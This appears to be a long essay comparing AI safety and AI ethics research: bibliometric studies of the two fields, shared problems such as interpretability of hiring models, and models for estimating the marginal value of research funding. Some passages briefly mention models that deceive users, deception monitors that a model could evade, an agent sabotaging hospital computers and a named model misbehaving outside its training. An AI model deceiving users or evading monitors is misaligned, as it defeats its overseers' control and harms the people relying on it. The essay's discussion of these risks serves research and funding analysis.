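Some people can work in both fields. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller picked out 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists to label each paper as safety, ethics or mixed, and labelled authors according to their papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were labelled mixed.

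This probably overstates how easily people move between fields. A single keyword from the other list makes a paper mixed, and the label does not distinguish a researcher who switched fields from one who has always combined them. But only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, so many of the mixed authors must have written separate papers on each side.

Roytburg and Miller also looked at who writes papers with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field, compared with about half if safety and ethics authors had chosen partners without regard to field. The separate figures, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, combine to exactly 83.1% if there are only two groups, so the calculation seems to leave out authors who work in both fields or assign each of them to one. The 83.1% figure may therefore describe specialists better than other authors.

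Roytburg and Miller are most worried that the links between the fields depend on very few people. Chains of co-authors connect many safety researchers to ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% of authors appear in 88.1% of the shortest chains. However, when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all research depends on a few well-connected people, so safety and ethics are hardly special in this. A better sign of a gap is that only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network.

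Differences in training also limit collaboration. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Those with a technical focus worked with other disciplines less often and tended to place less value on research with human participants. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so researchers who never attend it may well collaborate even less.

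This suggests that the fields compete little for established researchers and more for newcomers such as our graduate. But if she hadn't joined one field, she might not have joined the other either. About 94% of the 102,329 papers Roytburg and Miller started with did not count as safety or ethics. The number that did rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. When a safety team hires a machine-learning graduate, it probably draws her away from ordinary AI research more often than from ethics. If that research would have made AI more powerful without making it safer, people in both fields may be glad it was not done.

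### Problems the fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the two fields miss chances to help each other. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main ethics conferences and the rest from a collection of safety research that includes work by 35 laboratories and individuals. The language model GPT-6 Luna then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it discussed the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. A score of 3 or more counts as "yes" in the table, which omits 19 papers with no full text online.

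| Type of engagement | Discusses the other field's positions | Brings the concerns together | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | No | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 |

The small numbers are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, and their scores at first matched the model's only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the higher agreement is not a fully independent check.

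The study describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the disagreement between the fields, but its scores can only show that a paper doesn't discuss it. A paper on how robots cope with unfamiliar rooms has little reason to discuss racial bias. Most of the 95.4% of papers scored as disengaged probably reflect ordinary specialisation. The figure does not show that the fields compete, and only 32 papers were confrontational, which suggests that open hostility is rare in print. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but both rates were low, at 1.5% and 0.3%.

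There is more overlap in what researchers study than in whom they talk to. These are some of the shared problems that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found:

| Problem | What ethics researchers tend to study | What safety researchers tend to study |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody understands how a system decides | Explanations that are missing, unsuitable or of no use to the person affected | The inner workings of models, to monitor and control them |
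| Tests do not measure what they claim to | Fairness and equal outcomes | Failures, misuse and dangerous capabilities |
| Conditions change after training | Whether a fair system stays fair | Whether a reliable system stays reliable |
| Training data is secret | Copyright, abusive material and accountability | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Rules are weak | Who is liable for harm | Technical reliability throughout a system's life |

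About 30% of the 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Many of the bridging papers use a safety technique to study an ethical question, such as whose values a model should follow. None of them covers making models robust against attack, a topic in about 20% of disengaged papers. So engineers in one field rarely use the other's results.

The results of ethics and safety work sometimes conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have made the models more biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that it is harder to make a system both private and robust than to achieve either alone. A developer who gives one problem to an ethics team and the other to a safety team may not notice the conflict until the two fixes interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend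 studying such conflicts systematically, which seems a better use of a joint project than calling for more dialogue.

Work on current systems might also reduce the risk of catastrophe indirectly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* describes ways today's AI could affect existential risks from other sources. For instance, AI-generated misinformation could make a pandemic worse by leading people to distrust health authorities. This does not make every misinformation project a safety project, since a project's effect on the overall risk may be tiny.

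### Seeing inside a hiring model

Interpretability is the most promising area of overlap, because a rejected job applicant and a safety researcher both want to know why a model did what it did. Gao and colleagues could only compare the answers that hiring models gave to matched candidates, but a researcher with access to a model's internals could also investigate why it gave those answers.

When a language model processes a job application, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder helps researchers interpret them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. A researcher looks at which texts activate a feature, guesses what it stands for, then suppresses it and checks whether the model's answer changes. If a feature responds to distinctively Black names, and suppressing it changes who gets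 an interview, she has good evidence of how the discrimination happens. A safety researcher could follow the same steps to look for a feature that is active when a model deceives its user. Roytburg and Miller recommend using interpretability in bias audits for this sort of reason.

Both researchers can also misidentify what a feature stands for. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a study which found that tools meant to detect whether a sentence is true may instead respond to something simpler, such as whether it contains a "not". Similarly, a feature that seems to stand for race might really respond to the applicant's neighbourhood. A reliable way to check what a feature stands for would therefore help both fields.

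Beyond that point, their needs differ. The applicant wants to know what she could change or where to appeal, and a list of features gives her neither. Bo and colleagues recall that researchers developed many methods for explaining AI decisions on the assumption that explanations help people work with AI. Experiments later showed that explanations can make people rely too much on the AI and make worse decisions. The safety researcher needs a tool that still works on a model much more capable than any hiring system, and perhaps on one that behaves deceptively.

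### Counting a shared benefit once

Suppose the graduate has a fourth option, developing that method for checking features. It would do 8 units of good by reducing present harms and 7 by reducing the risk of catastrophe. Both figures include the same 2 units, which come from preventing incidents such as an AI agent sabotaging a hospital's computers. Near-term researchers count these incidents as present harm, and safety researchers count them as early loss of control. The total is therefore 8 + 7 − 2 = 13 units.

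| Project | Less present harm | Less risk of catastrophe | Counted in both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring audits | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Shared method | 8 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| Safety project | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

After the subtraction, the safety project is slightly better than the shared method, which would otherwise seem to win by 15 to 14. The shared method still beats the hiring audits.

Those 13 units assume that people in both fields will use the method. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field, so a safety researcher who publishes only in the usual safety venues should not count on auditors using it. If the chance that they do is one in four, the 6 units of good that only auditors can deliver fall to an expected 1.5, and the total falls to 8.5. The hiring audits are then the better choice. Including an auditor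 in the project from the start may be worthwhile, even if that slows it down.

Joint funding can also lead to double counting. If a civil-rights foundation and an existential-risk fund share the cost of a project that does 13 units of good, and each reports all 13, together they claim 26. They can avoid this by reporting the total once and comparing what each gets for its share with what the same money would buy elsewhere. Suppose all three projects cost the same, and either funder could pay for part of a dedicated project and get a proportional result.

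| Funder | Share of the cost | What that share would buy in a dedicated project | What the funder gets from the shared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-rights foundation | 60% | 6 (hiring audits) | 8 |
| Existential-risk fund | 40% | 5.6 (safety project) | 7 |

Both funders do better by their own standards with the shared method, even though it does less good overall than the safety project. The foundation would never have paid for the safety project, so putting all of the two funders' money into it was not a real option. A funder who cared equally about both kinds of benefit should pay for the safety project.

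A dedicated project has a bigger advantage over a shared one when one benefit is much larger than the other. If the safety project were worth 100 units, a shared version that kept 80% of its effect would lose 20. To make up for that, its reduction in present harm would have to be worth twice as much as the hiring audits.

Dedicated projects also do better when a tool is useless until it is very good, because a shared project that gets halfway to each goal might help nobody. For example, a court may reject an explanation that is only roughly right, and a monitor for deception is little use if the model can easily evade it.

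## Calculating what an extra researcher or dollar achieves

The figures of 10 units of good for the graduate's hiring audits and 14 for her safety project were invented. A funder who wants better figures has to estimate what the next dollar would achieve in each field. The usual method compares the fields' scale, tractability and neglectedness. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, defines these terms exactly.

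### Three ratios

Each factor is a ratio. Scale is the good done for each 1% of the problem solved. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources. Multiplied together, they give

(good ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ dollar) = good ÷ dollar.

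The percentage solved and the percentage increase each appear in one numerator and one denominator, so they cancel. For example, suppose solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, or 10 for each 1% solved, and each 1% increase in spending solves 0.2% of the problem. If the field has $10 million, another $1 million is a 10% increase and does 10 × 0.2 × 10 = 20 units of good.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the formula only restates good done per dollar, because the middle terms cancel. That is true, but the separate terms are still useful because a funder can try to look up how much is spent on safety research, while nobody can look up how much good a dollar does there. The essay is also right that the formula fails for a problem nobody has worked on, since any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms.

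Many people use the method more loosely and give each factor a score. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) rates problems with dots, giving the problem of teaching a system human values three for importance and two each for neglectedness and tractability. A reader cannot tell whether three dots mean 1.5 times as much as two or 100 times as much. 80,000 Hours avoids this by making every two points on its scale stand for a factor of ten, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

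### Logarithmic returns

If a field has already spent R dollars, one more is an increase of 1/R. The good it does also falls as 1/R if each 1% increase keeps solving the same amount of the problem. This is what happens when returns are logarithmic, meaning that the total good done is

G = a ln R + b,

where ln is the natural logarithm and a and b are constants. The next dollar adds the slope of this curve, a/R. Each doubling of R adds the same amount, so going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. If a is the same in both fields, the next $1 million does 100 times as much good in the smaller one.

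In a series of essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research group, Owen Cotton-Barratt explains why a field might behave like this. A field could have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all equally worth solving. Researchers who start with the cheapest would spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. Each batch would do as much good as the one before but cost ten times as much.

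The argument assumes that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. It depends less on researchers knowing which problems are easy. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, researchers work on 100 problems at once, and doubling total spending from 1,000 units to 2,000 divides the value of the next unit by 1.4. Logarithmic returns would divide it by 2.

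Some evidence comes from older sciences. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown at a steady pace, although spending on research has grown exponentially. *Pushing the complexity barrier* (Gros, 2012) finds a similar pattern in life expectancy and weather forecasting, and concludes that many small and medium-sized projects are a better use of money than a few large ones.

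Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields, and safety research is young enough for this to matter. Cotton-Barratt cites a study in which the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. If results follow the same rule, the value of the next dollar falls only as 1/√R, and the smaller field's advantage in the example above is a factor of 10 instead of 100. A dollar may also buy more research than it used to, now that AI agents can do some of the work, so past spending may overstate how much effort the field has had.

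*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* points out that diminishing returns don't guarantee that the less crowded problem is the better one. If a is 1,000 in a field that has spent $100 million and 10 in a field that has spent $10 million, the next $1 million does 10 units of good in the crowded field and 1 in the neglected one.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Work on controlling a superintelligent system may bring little benefit until somebody solves the whole problem. Nobody knows whether the solution will cost $2 billion or $50 billion. Cotton-Barratt has a model for problems like this.

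Suppose the solution costs C, which lies somewhere between a lowest plausible cost L and a highest plausible cost U. Someone who doesn't know even the right order of magnitude can treat every doubling of the cost as equally likely to contain C. This is called a log-uniform distribution. The chance that x dollars are enough is then

P(C ≤ x) = ln(x/L) / ln(U/L).

The field has now spent R without success, which rules out every cost up to R. The probability that remains is ln(U/R) / ln(U/L). Of this, the part between R and R + d is ln((R + d)/R) / ln(U/L). Dividing the part by the whole gives the chance that d more dollars solve the problem:

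ln(1 + d/R) / ln(U/R) ≈ d / (R ln(U/R)).

The approximation works when d is small compared with R. The lowest cost, L, has dropped out.

If a solution does B units of good, the next dollar is worth B / (R ln(U/R)). Cotton-Barratt observes that this matches the three-factor method, although he did not set out to reproduce it. B is the scale, 1/R is the neglectedness and 1/ln(U/R) is the tractability. The logarithm makes tractability matter less than one might expect. For a field that has spent $1 billion (R), raising the highest plausible cost (U) from $100 billion to $10 trillion only halves the chance that the next dollar brings success.

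That holds only if the problem has a solution. If the probability that it can be solved for U or less is p, the whole expression has to be multiplied by p, which could be tiny, or zero for something impossible like a perpetual motion machine.

### A million dollars for each field

This example applies the model to two fields, and all its inputs are invented. Solving the safety problem would avert a 1% chance that all 8 billion people die, which is 80 million expected deaths. Solving the near-term problem, perhaps dangerous medical advice from chatbots, would avert 100,000 deaths.

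| | Safety | Near-term harm |
|---|---|---|
| Spent so far (R) | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Highest plausible cost (U) | $100 billion | $500 million |
| ln(U/R) | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Chance that the next $1 million solves it | 0.022% | 0.87% |
| Expected deaths averted by a solution | 80 million | 100,000 |
| Expected lives saved by the next $1 million | about 17,400 | about 870 |

The next $1 million is 40 times as likely to solve the near-term problem as the safety problem, but solving the safety problem would save 800 times as many expected lives, so the money would save 20 times as many expected lives if spent on safety. At $100,000 a year, the graduate's three years would save about 5,200 expected lives in safety or 260 in near-term work, if she is a typical researcher and would not take a place from someone else.

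The ranking depends on the assumption that a solution averts a 1% chance of extinction. If it averts a chance q instead, the safety figure is q × 8 billion × 0.000217, which equals the near-term figure of 870 when q is 0.05%. If q is lower than that, the near-term problem is the better choice.

It doesn't take much pessimism to get there. Someone might put the risk of extinction at 5%, suppose that the solution would remove a tenth of it, and give companies a one-in-ten chance of using the solution, which makes 0.05%. But the one-in-ten discount for adoption applies to near-term work too, as it did to the hiring audits. It cuts the near-term figure to 87 and puts safety ahead again.

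The figures also apply only to the next $1 million. A donor who gave $100 million to the near-term field would have a 48% chance of solving the problem (ln(150/50) / ln(500/50)) and would save about 47,700 expected lives, not the 87,000 you get by multiplying 870 by 100. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* warns that neglected problems would suddenly become overcrowded if a whole community chose its work this way.

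### Solutions that would come anyway

The calculation so far credits the extra money with the entire solution. But Cotton-Barratt writes that a solvable problem will probably be solved eventually, so extra research mainly brings the solution forward.

If a field spends $250 million a year, another $1 million brings later results forward by 1/250 of a year, or about a day and a half. Let S be annual spending and B now the value of having the solution a year sooner. Cotton-Barratt assumes that spending grows at a steady rate, that other funders do not react, and that B stays the same from year to year. Each extra dollar is then worth about

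pB / (S ln(U/R)).

He applies this to nuclear fusion. If S is $5 billion, B is $1,000 billion and there is an even chance of success before total spending has grown a hundredfold, each dollar is worth about $22 to society.

In the two invented fields, suppose annual spending is a quarter of the total so far, or $250 million for safety and $12.5 million for near-term harm. Suppose also that the 1% risk of extinction is spread evenly over 20 years, and that the near-term problem kills 10,000 people a year for ten years. A year's head start is then worth 4 million expected lives in safety and 10,000 in near-term work. The next $1 million saves about 3,470 expected lives in safety and 350 in near-term work. Safety is now only 10 times better, and near-term work moves slightly ahead if the chance of extinction averted is 0.1% instead of 1%.

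The correction is larger for safety because the hypothetical risk lasts longer, so one year is a smaller part of it. If the same 1% risk fell entirely within the next four years, getting results a year sooner would be worth five times as much, but the research would also have less time to succeed.

Extra money can also attract other funders or put them off. Once the problem is solved, money that others would have spent on it can go to something else. Cotton-Barratt thinks this last effect will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two.

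### Guesses multiplied by guesses

80,000 Hours would consider a ratio of 10 or 20 a close call. A factor of 20 is 2.6 points on its scale, and it is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least 4 points, a factor of 100.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, published in July 2026 but written some years earlier, shows why. It estimates that the safety field has paid between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk. This assumes that the field has lowered the risk by 0.01% to 2% and has 300 to 10,000 members, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years on average. Combining the four most favourable figures would give about $315,000, and the four least favourable $10.5 billion, but all four guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

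If 0.01 percentage points means 800,000 expected lives, the range is about $2 to $1,560 per life. The worked example's figures of about $58 per life for safety and $1,150 for near-term work both fall within that range, so a funder can't use an estimate this loose to decide which field is better. The estimate is also an average, not a marginal value. According to the essay, the field may not have lowered the risk at all, since warnings about powerful AI may have encouraged people to build it.

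The calculation also requires a guess about the value of the future. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* values the same 0.01-point reduction at anywhere from 800,000 to 5 × 10⁵¹ lives, depending on which people are counted.

Near-term work has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *How Good Is NLP?* (2021) offers language technology researchers a similar framework for choosing topics. It says the framework's terms are "not directly calculable" and advises against using the framework yet when the stakes are high.

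Medical researchers can compare growth in their budgets with growth in healthy life expectancy. Cotton-Barratt supposes that funding rises by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so each 3% increase yields about 0.6 months. AI safety researchers have no comparable outcome to measure their spending against.

### When the next dollar does more than the last

An extra researcher or dollar sometimes achieves more than the one before. *A cause can be too neglected*, which discusses neglected animal-welfare problems such as fish bred for bait, argues that the first people in a field have to build its knowledge from scratch and probably start an organisation staffed by beginners. If that costs $2 million before anyone gets a result, a donor with $1 million may achieve nothing unless someone else adds to it.

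According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), much safety research makes small improvements to existing techniques, but more exploratory work has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to competitors. Companies therefore probably do too little exploratory work. An outside funder who can pay the whole upfront cost may achieve more by funding it than by adding a little to work that companies already have reason to do.

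*Against neglectedness* raises the related problem that some work does hardly any good until it is finished. A vaccine that is 90% finished protects nobody. Cotton-Barratt's model can handle this, because it assigns no value to partial solutions and still produces a smooth return when nobody knows how much more work is needed. If a solution is known to need at least $5 billion more, the next $1 million has no chance of completing it but can still bring it closer.

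Extra spending can remain just as valuable even as progress slows. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, measure reliability in "nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. If catastrophe strikes at random at a constant rate, each extra nine makes it ten times rarer, so civilisation lasts ten times longer on average. If each nine also costs ten times as much as the one before, the number of nines grows only logarithmically with spending, but civilisation's expected lifetime grows in proportion to it. The next dollar is then worth as much as the previous one.

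This works only for someone who counts future generations and expects the reliability to last. Among people alive now, cutting the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.1% saves 72 million expected lives, while cutting it further to 0.01% saves only 7.2 million.

### What neglect can mean

A field may have few researchers because others have looked at it and found nothing they could do. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes study how to prevent it, partly because many scientists think it is too hard. In that case, the lack of research raises the field's neglectedness score but should also lower its tractability score, and a funder who looks only at spending will miss the second effect.

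But a field can also be neglected because the people it would help have little influence. 80,000 Hours thinks that most people greatly undervalue future generations, so someone who values them more should find good opportunities that others have passed over. The same reasoning applies to job applicants who never learn that software played a part in their rejection. A funder therefore has to find out why others have stayed out of a field.

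Failed attempts are also hard to interpret. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies someone who can't tell whether an approach failed because it was bad or because the problem is hard. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each approach has a 50% chance of being sound. In a year, a sound approach succeeds 80% of the time on an easy problem and 20% of the time on a hard one. An unsound approach never succeeds.

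If the first approach fails for a year, the chance that it is sound falls from 50% to 33%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 60%. If a second approach then fails for a year, the chance that the first is sound rises to 36%, because the problem now seems harder and a year of failure is weaker evidence against any approach. Wu shows that the best strategy alternates between trying new ideas and returning to old ones. Researchers would have no reason to return to old ideas if they knew how hard the problem was.

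The interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind who gave up on reverse-engineering whole models may have been right to stop, but it may make sense for someone to try again later. A small budget doesn't show whether people gave an approach a fair trial or dropped it after a bad year.

### Where the field ends

The 1/R in the formula also depends on what counts as spending on the problem. In the late 2010s, supporters of safety research often said that fewer than 100 people were working on it, or that it received less than $50 million a year. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post from 2020, argues that these figures leave out academics who never call their work AI safety, such as those who make models more robust or easier to understand.

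The post starts with roughly 84,000 to 103,000 academics who work on AI. It uses a guess for the share of their research that overlaps with controlling advanced AI, and counts each unit of that research as 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem. Even after this discount, it concludes that academia may contribute about as much as the dedicated field, although it describes its estimates as very rough.

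One commenter thought the discount should be bigger because the core problems need focused attention, and credited the dedicated field with about 70% of the valuable work. Another remarked that people still consider animal welfare neglected even though many academics study animals. A third pointed out that nearly every cause gets help from neighbouring research, so counting that help changes the ranking only if safety gets more of it than other causes do.

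The worked example shows how much is at stake. Suppose that neighbouring fields have spent $9 billion on research with some bearing on safety.

| How to count the neighbouring $9 billion | R for safety | Lives saved by the next $1 million | Compared with near-term work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | $1 billion | 17,400 | 20 times |
| Count a fifth of it | $2.8 billion | 8,000 | 9 times |
| Count all of it | $10 billion | 3,470 | 4 times |

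These figures keep U, the highest plausible cost, at $100 billion. If U also has to include neighbouring work, and rises tenfold when R does, the last row falls to 1,740. But near-term work also has related research outside the field, such as the great deal of research on fraud that banks have paid for. If both R and U rise tenfold in both fields, the original ranking is restored.

The boundary can matter just as much within a field. Silva and Oduro counted safety papers and found that the share on catastrophic risk was 1.3% or about 60%, depending on what counted as relevant. A funder could therefore use the same list of papers to calculate values of R that differ by a factor of more than 40.

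80,000 Hours suggests counting only direct work as spending and then lowering the tractability score, since doubling a small dedicated field will achieve less if people in neighbouring fields have already tried the promising ideas. It also warns that a narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one. Malaria scores higher than global health, and discrimination by hiring software would probably score higher than "AI ethics". Advocates of either safety or near-term work can therefore make their own field look better by comparing one carefully chosen problem within it to the whole of the other field.

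### Lives and unfair rejections

The comparison was easy because the near-term problem in the example killed people, but the graduate's audits would mostly prevent unfair rejections. Suppose that the near-term solution would prevent 10 million unfair rejections instead of 100,000 deaths. The next $1 million would then prevent, on average, about 87,000 unfair rejections if spent on the near-term problem, or 17,400 deaths if spent on safety.

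Near-term work does more good if five rejections are worse than one death, but few people would accept that they are. If a thousand rejections are as bad as one death, the $1 million spent on near-term work does as much good as saving 87 lives. No experiment can show whether the right number is a hundred, a thousand or a million, and people who think discrimination is wrong regardless of the damage it does may refuse to give a number at all.

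80,000 Hours has a table for converting between extinction risk, economic output, income for the world's poorest people and years of healthy life. The organisation calls the conversions "extremely uncertain" and says they depend heavily on value judgements. The table has no column for injustice. If a funder converted an unfair rejection into lost income, discrimination against a highly paid applicant would count as worse than discrimination against a cleaner.

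It may be more honest to leave the two results in their own units. A board choosing between 17,400 lives and 87,000 fair hearings can see what it is giving up. If it sees only a score of 200 to 1, it is accepting someone else's view of what a fair hearing is worth, probably without knowing it.

### Ranges, sensitivity tests and better information

A funder can deal with some of this uncertainty by replacing each guess with a range. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses this approach to ask what share of its income a society should spend on the problem. If the share is s, his rule is

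s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk, so it is much the same as tractability. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1% and the value of a life is 180 years of average consumption, all deliberately low figures, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

Jones then varies the inputs. For instance, the risk ranges from 0 to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranges from none to all. Over many random draws, the best level of spending averages more than 8% of national income, but it is zero in some draws, mainly those where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Those draws are more informative than the average alone because they show which beliefs would justify spending nothing.

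A sensitivity test changes one input at a time. In the worked example, tractability for safety was 1/4.6, or about 0.22. Using Jones's 0.01 instead cuts the result from 17,400 lives to 800, just below the 870 for near-term work. This seems to contradict Cotton-Barratt's view that tractability matters less than the other factors, but his logarithm applies only if the problem can be solved. To get 0.01 from his model, one has to put the chance that it can be solved at about one in 22. It therefore matters more whether a solution exists at any plausible price than whether it costs $100 billion or $1 trillion.

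Sometimes the test shows that a bitter disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers an AI company that wants more computing power for safety research and can take it either from its customers or from research that makes its models more capable. Gan measures both options by the services customers would lose. Slowing capability research delays both better models and the day when the company finishes that research and can give the computing power to customers.

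So the answer depends on how much of its computing power the company could then use for customers. In Gan's main scenario, if the share is above 63.5%, the company gives up less by taking the computing power from customers now. Below that, it gives up less by taking it from capability research. Changing the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 25% doesn't move this threshold, so people who disagree about the danger can still agree on where the computing power should come from. The threshold does move with the amount of service that customers have to give up, and if that amount is high enough, taking the computing power from capability research is always the better choice. The numbers come from a scenario, not from data, but the company can use them to see which of its guesses to improve.

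When people can't agree on probabilities, Gan uses minimax regret, a rule that picks the option whose worst shortfall from the best choice is smallest. In the worked example, suppose the chance averted is either 1% or 0.01%. Choosing safety could fall short by up to about 700 lives, and choosing near-term work by up to 16,500, so the rule favours safety. If the funder also includes a case where the safety project raises the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it, the shortfall for safety could reach 18,200, and the rule favours near-term work. The result can therefore depend on which cases the funder includes.

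A funder can also pay for a study to find out which figure is right. Suppose that 1% and 0.01% are equally likely. Without the study, the funder would choose safety, where each $1 million saves about 8,770 expected lives. If the study could settle the question, the funder would choose safety half the time and save 17,400 lives per $1 million, and choose near-term work the other half and save 870. The average is 9,120, or 350 more than without the study, so the study would be worth just under 4% of the budget.

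The study's value comes entirely from the chance that it changes the funder's decision. If the two possibilities were 1% and 0.1%, safety research would be better in both cases, at least before the correction for earlier arrival, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision. A study that is sometimes wrong is worth less than 4%, and one that arrives after the funder has spent the money is worth nothing to that funder.

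Research on a neglected problem can also produce this sort of information. 80,000 Hours points out that a problem nobody has tried to solve could easily prove more tractable than people think. A cheap pilot project may therefore be a good use of money even if its own expected results are poor.

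## What expert rankings of AI risks and research areas show

A funder who doesn't trust a calculation full of guesses can instead use the scores that several groups have compiled from expert opinion. The experts have to make the same guesses, even though their scores look much easier to use than a formula. The organisers of each ranking also decide whom to ask and what counts as a high score.

### One researcher's scores from 2020

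In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much they could help prevent an existential catastrophe. He also scored how neglected each area was and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
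| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (turning many people's preferences into one decision) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they decide) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent learning (training AI agents to deal with each other) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
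| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Accountability and fairness rank surprisingly far above robustness in a list about human extinction. Critch's reason is political. He uses the term "governance demand" for social or political pressure on companies to make AI do something, such as treat people fairly or avoid wiping them out. Legislators rarely require what seems technically impossible. If the method needed to meet a demand is ten years of research away, companies can say, perhaps sincerely, that nobody could comply, but that excuse is much weaker once researchers have published a method that works.

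Critch therefore wants computer scientists to guess what the public will demand over the next 10 to 30 years and start on solutions early, without exaggerating how good they are. He thinks fairness research already does this for an existing demand, and that it makes the idea of governing AI more credible. He also worried that alignment research mostly studied one person with one AI system, which he considered inadequate for a society with many of both.

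Robustness scored poorly partly because researchers in the area paid little attention to how AI systems interact with each other and with institutions. Critch also expected companies to fund robustness research anyway, since they can't sell products that fail whenever conditions change.

New York's hiring-audit law supports part of this argument. The impact ratio was already a familiar measure, so the city could require employers to publish one. But researchers found very few published audits, so showing that a demand is feasible isn't enough to get it met. There is even less evidence for the argument's next step, that credible rules about fairness make people more willing to accept rules meant to prevent extinction.

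Some of the forecasts for 2030 already look accurate. Critch expected interpretability to become much less neglected, and it was the largest topic among the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted. Developers now routinely train chatbots on people's preferences. Fairness research is also crowded, at least in academic publishing. Critch expected accountability to remain fairly neglected, which fits the poor record of the hiring audits. These comparisons are loose, because a count of papers shows how much work people do, while Critch was judging how much more the world needs.

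Critch's low score for robustness has held up less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in situations unlike its training, which was a failure of robustness and clearly a safety problem. Critch could still argue that Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to fix it.

The scores also aren't advice about where to work. On helpfulness alone, fairness ties for fourth place. If we multiply helpfulness by neglect in 2020, accountability leads with 56 and interpretability gets 48, but fairness falls to seventh with 18, behind agent foundations with 24. Critch didn't do this multiplication, and it treats his scores as more exact than they are. But citing fairness's 6 out of 10 for helpfulness as a reason to join the field leaves out its 3 out of 10 for neglect.

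The obvious weakness of Critch's rankings is that they reflect one person's theory of how catastrophe happens. A reader who expects the danger to come from a single system that misleads its developers could accept every fact in his argument and still reverse most of the rankings.

### A survey with three votes for the winner

A survey can at least average out one person's peculiarities. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 researchers on 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security. They had invited 515 people, most of whom had written important papers in those areas. They did the work for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, to help funders decide which research reduces risk most per extra dollar.

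Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about a research area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

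| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
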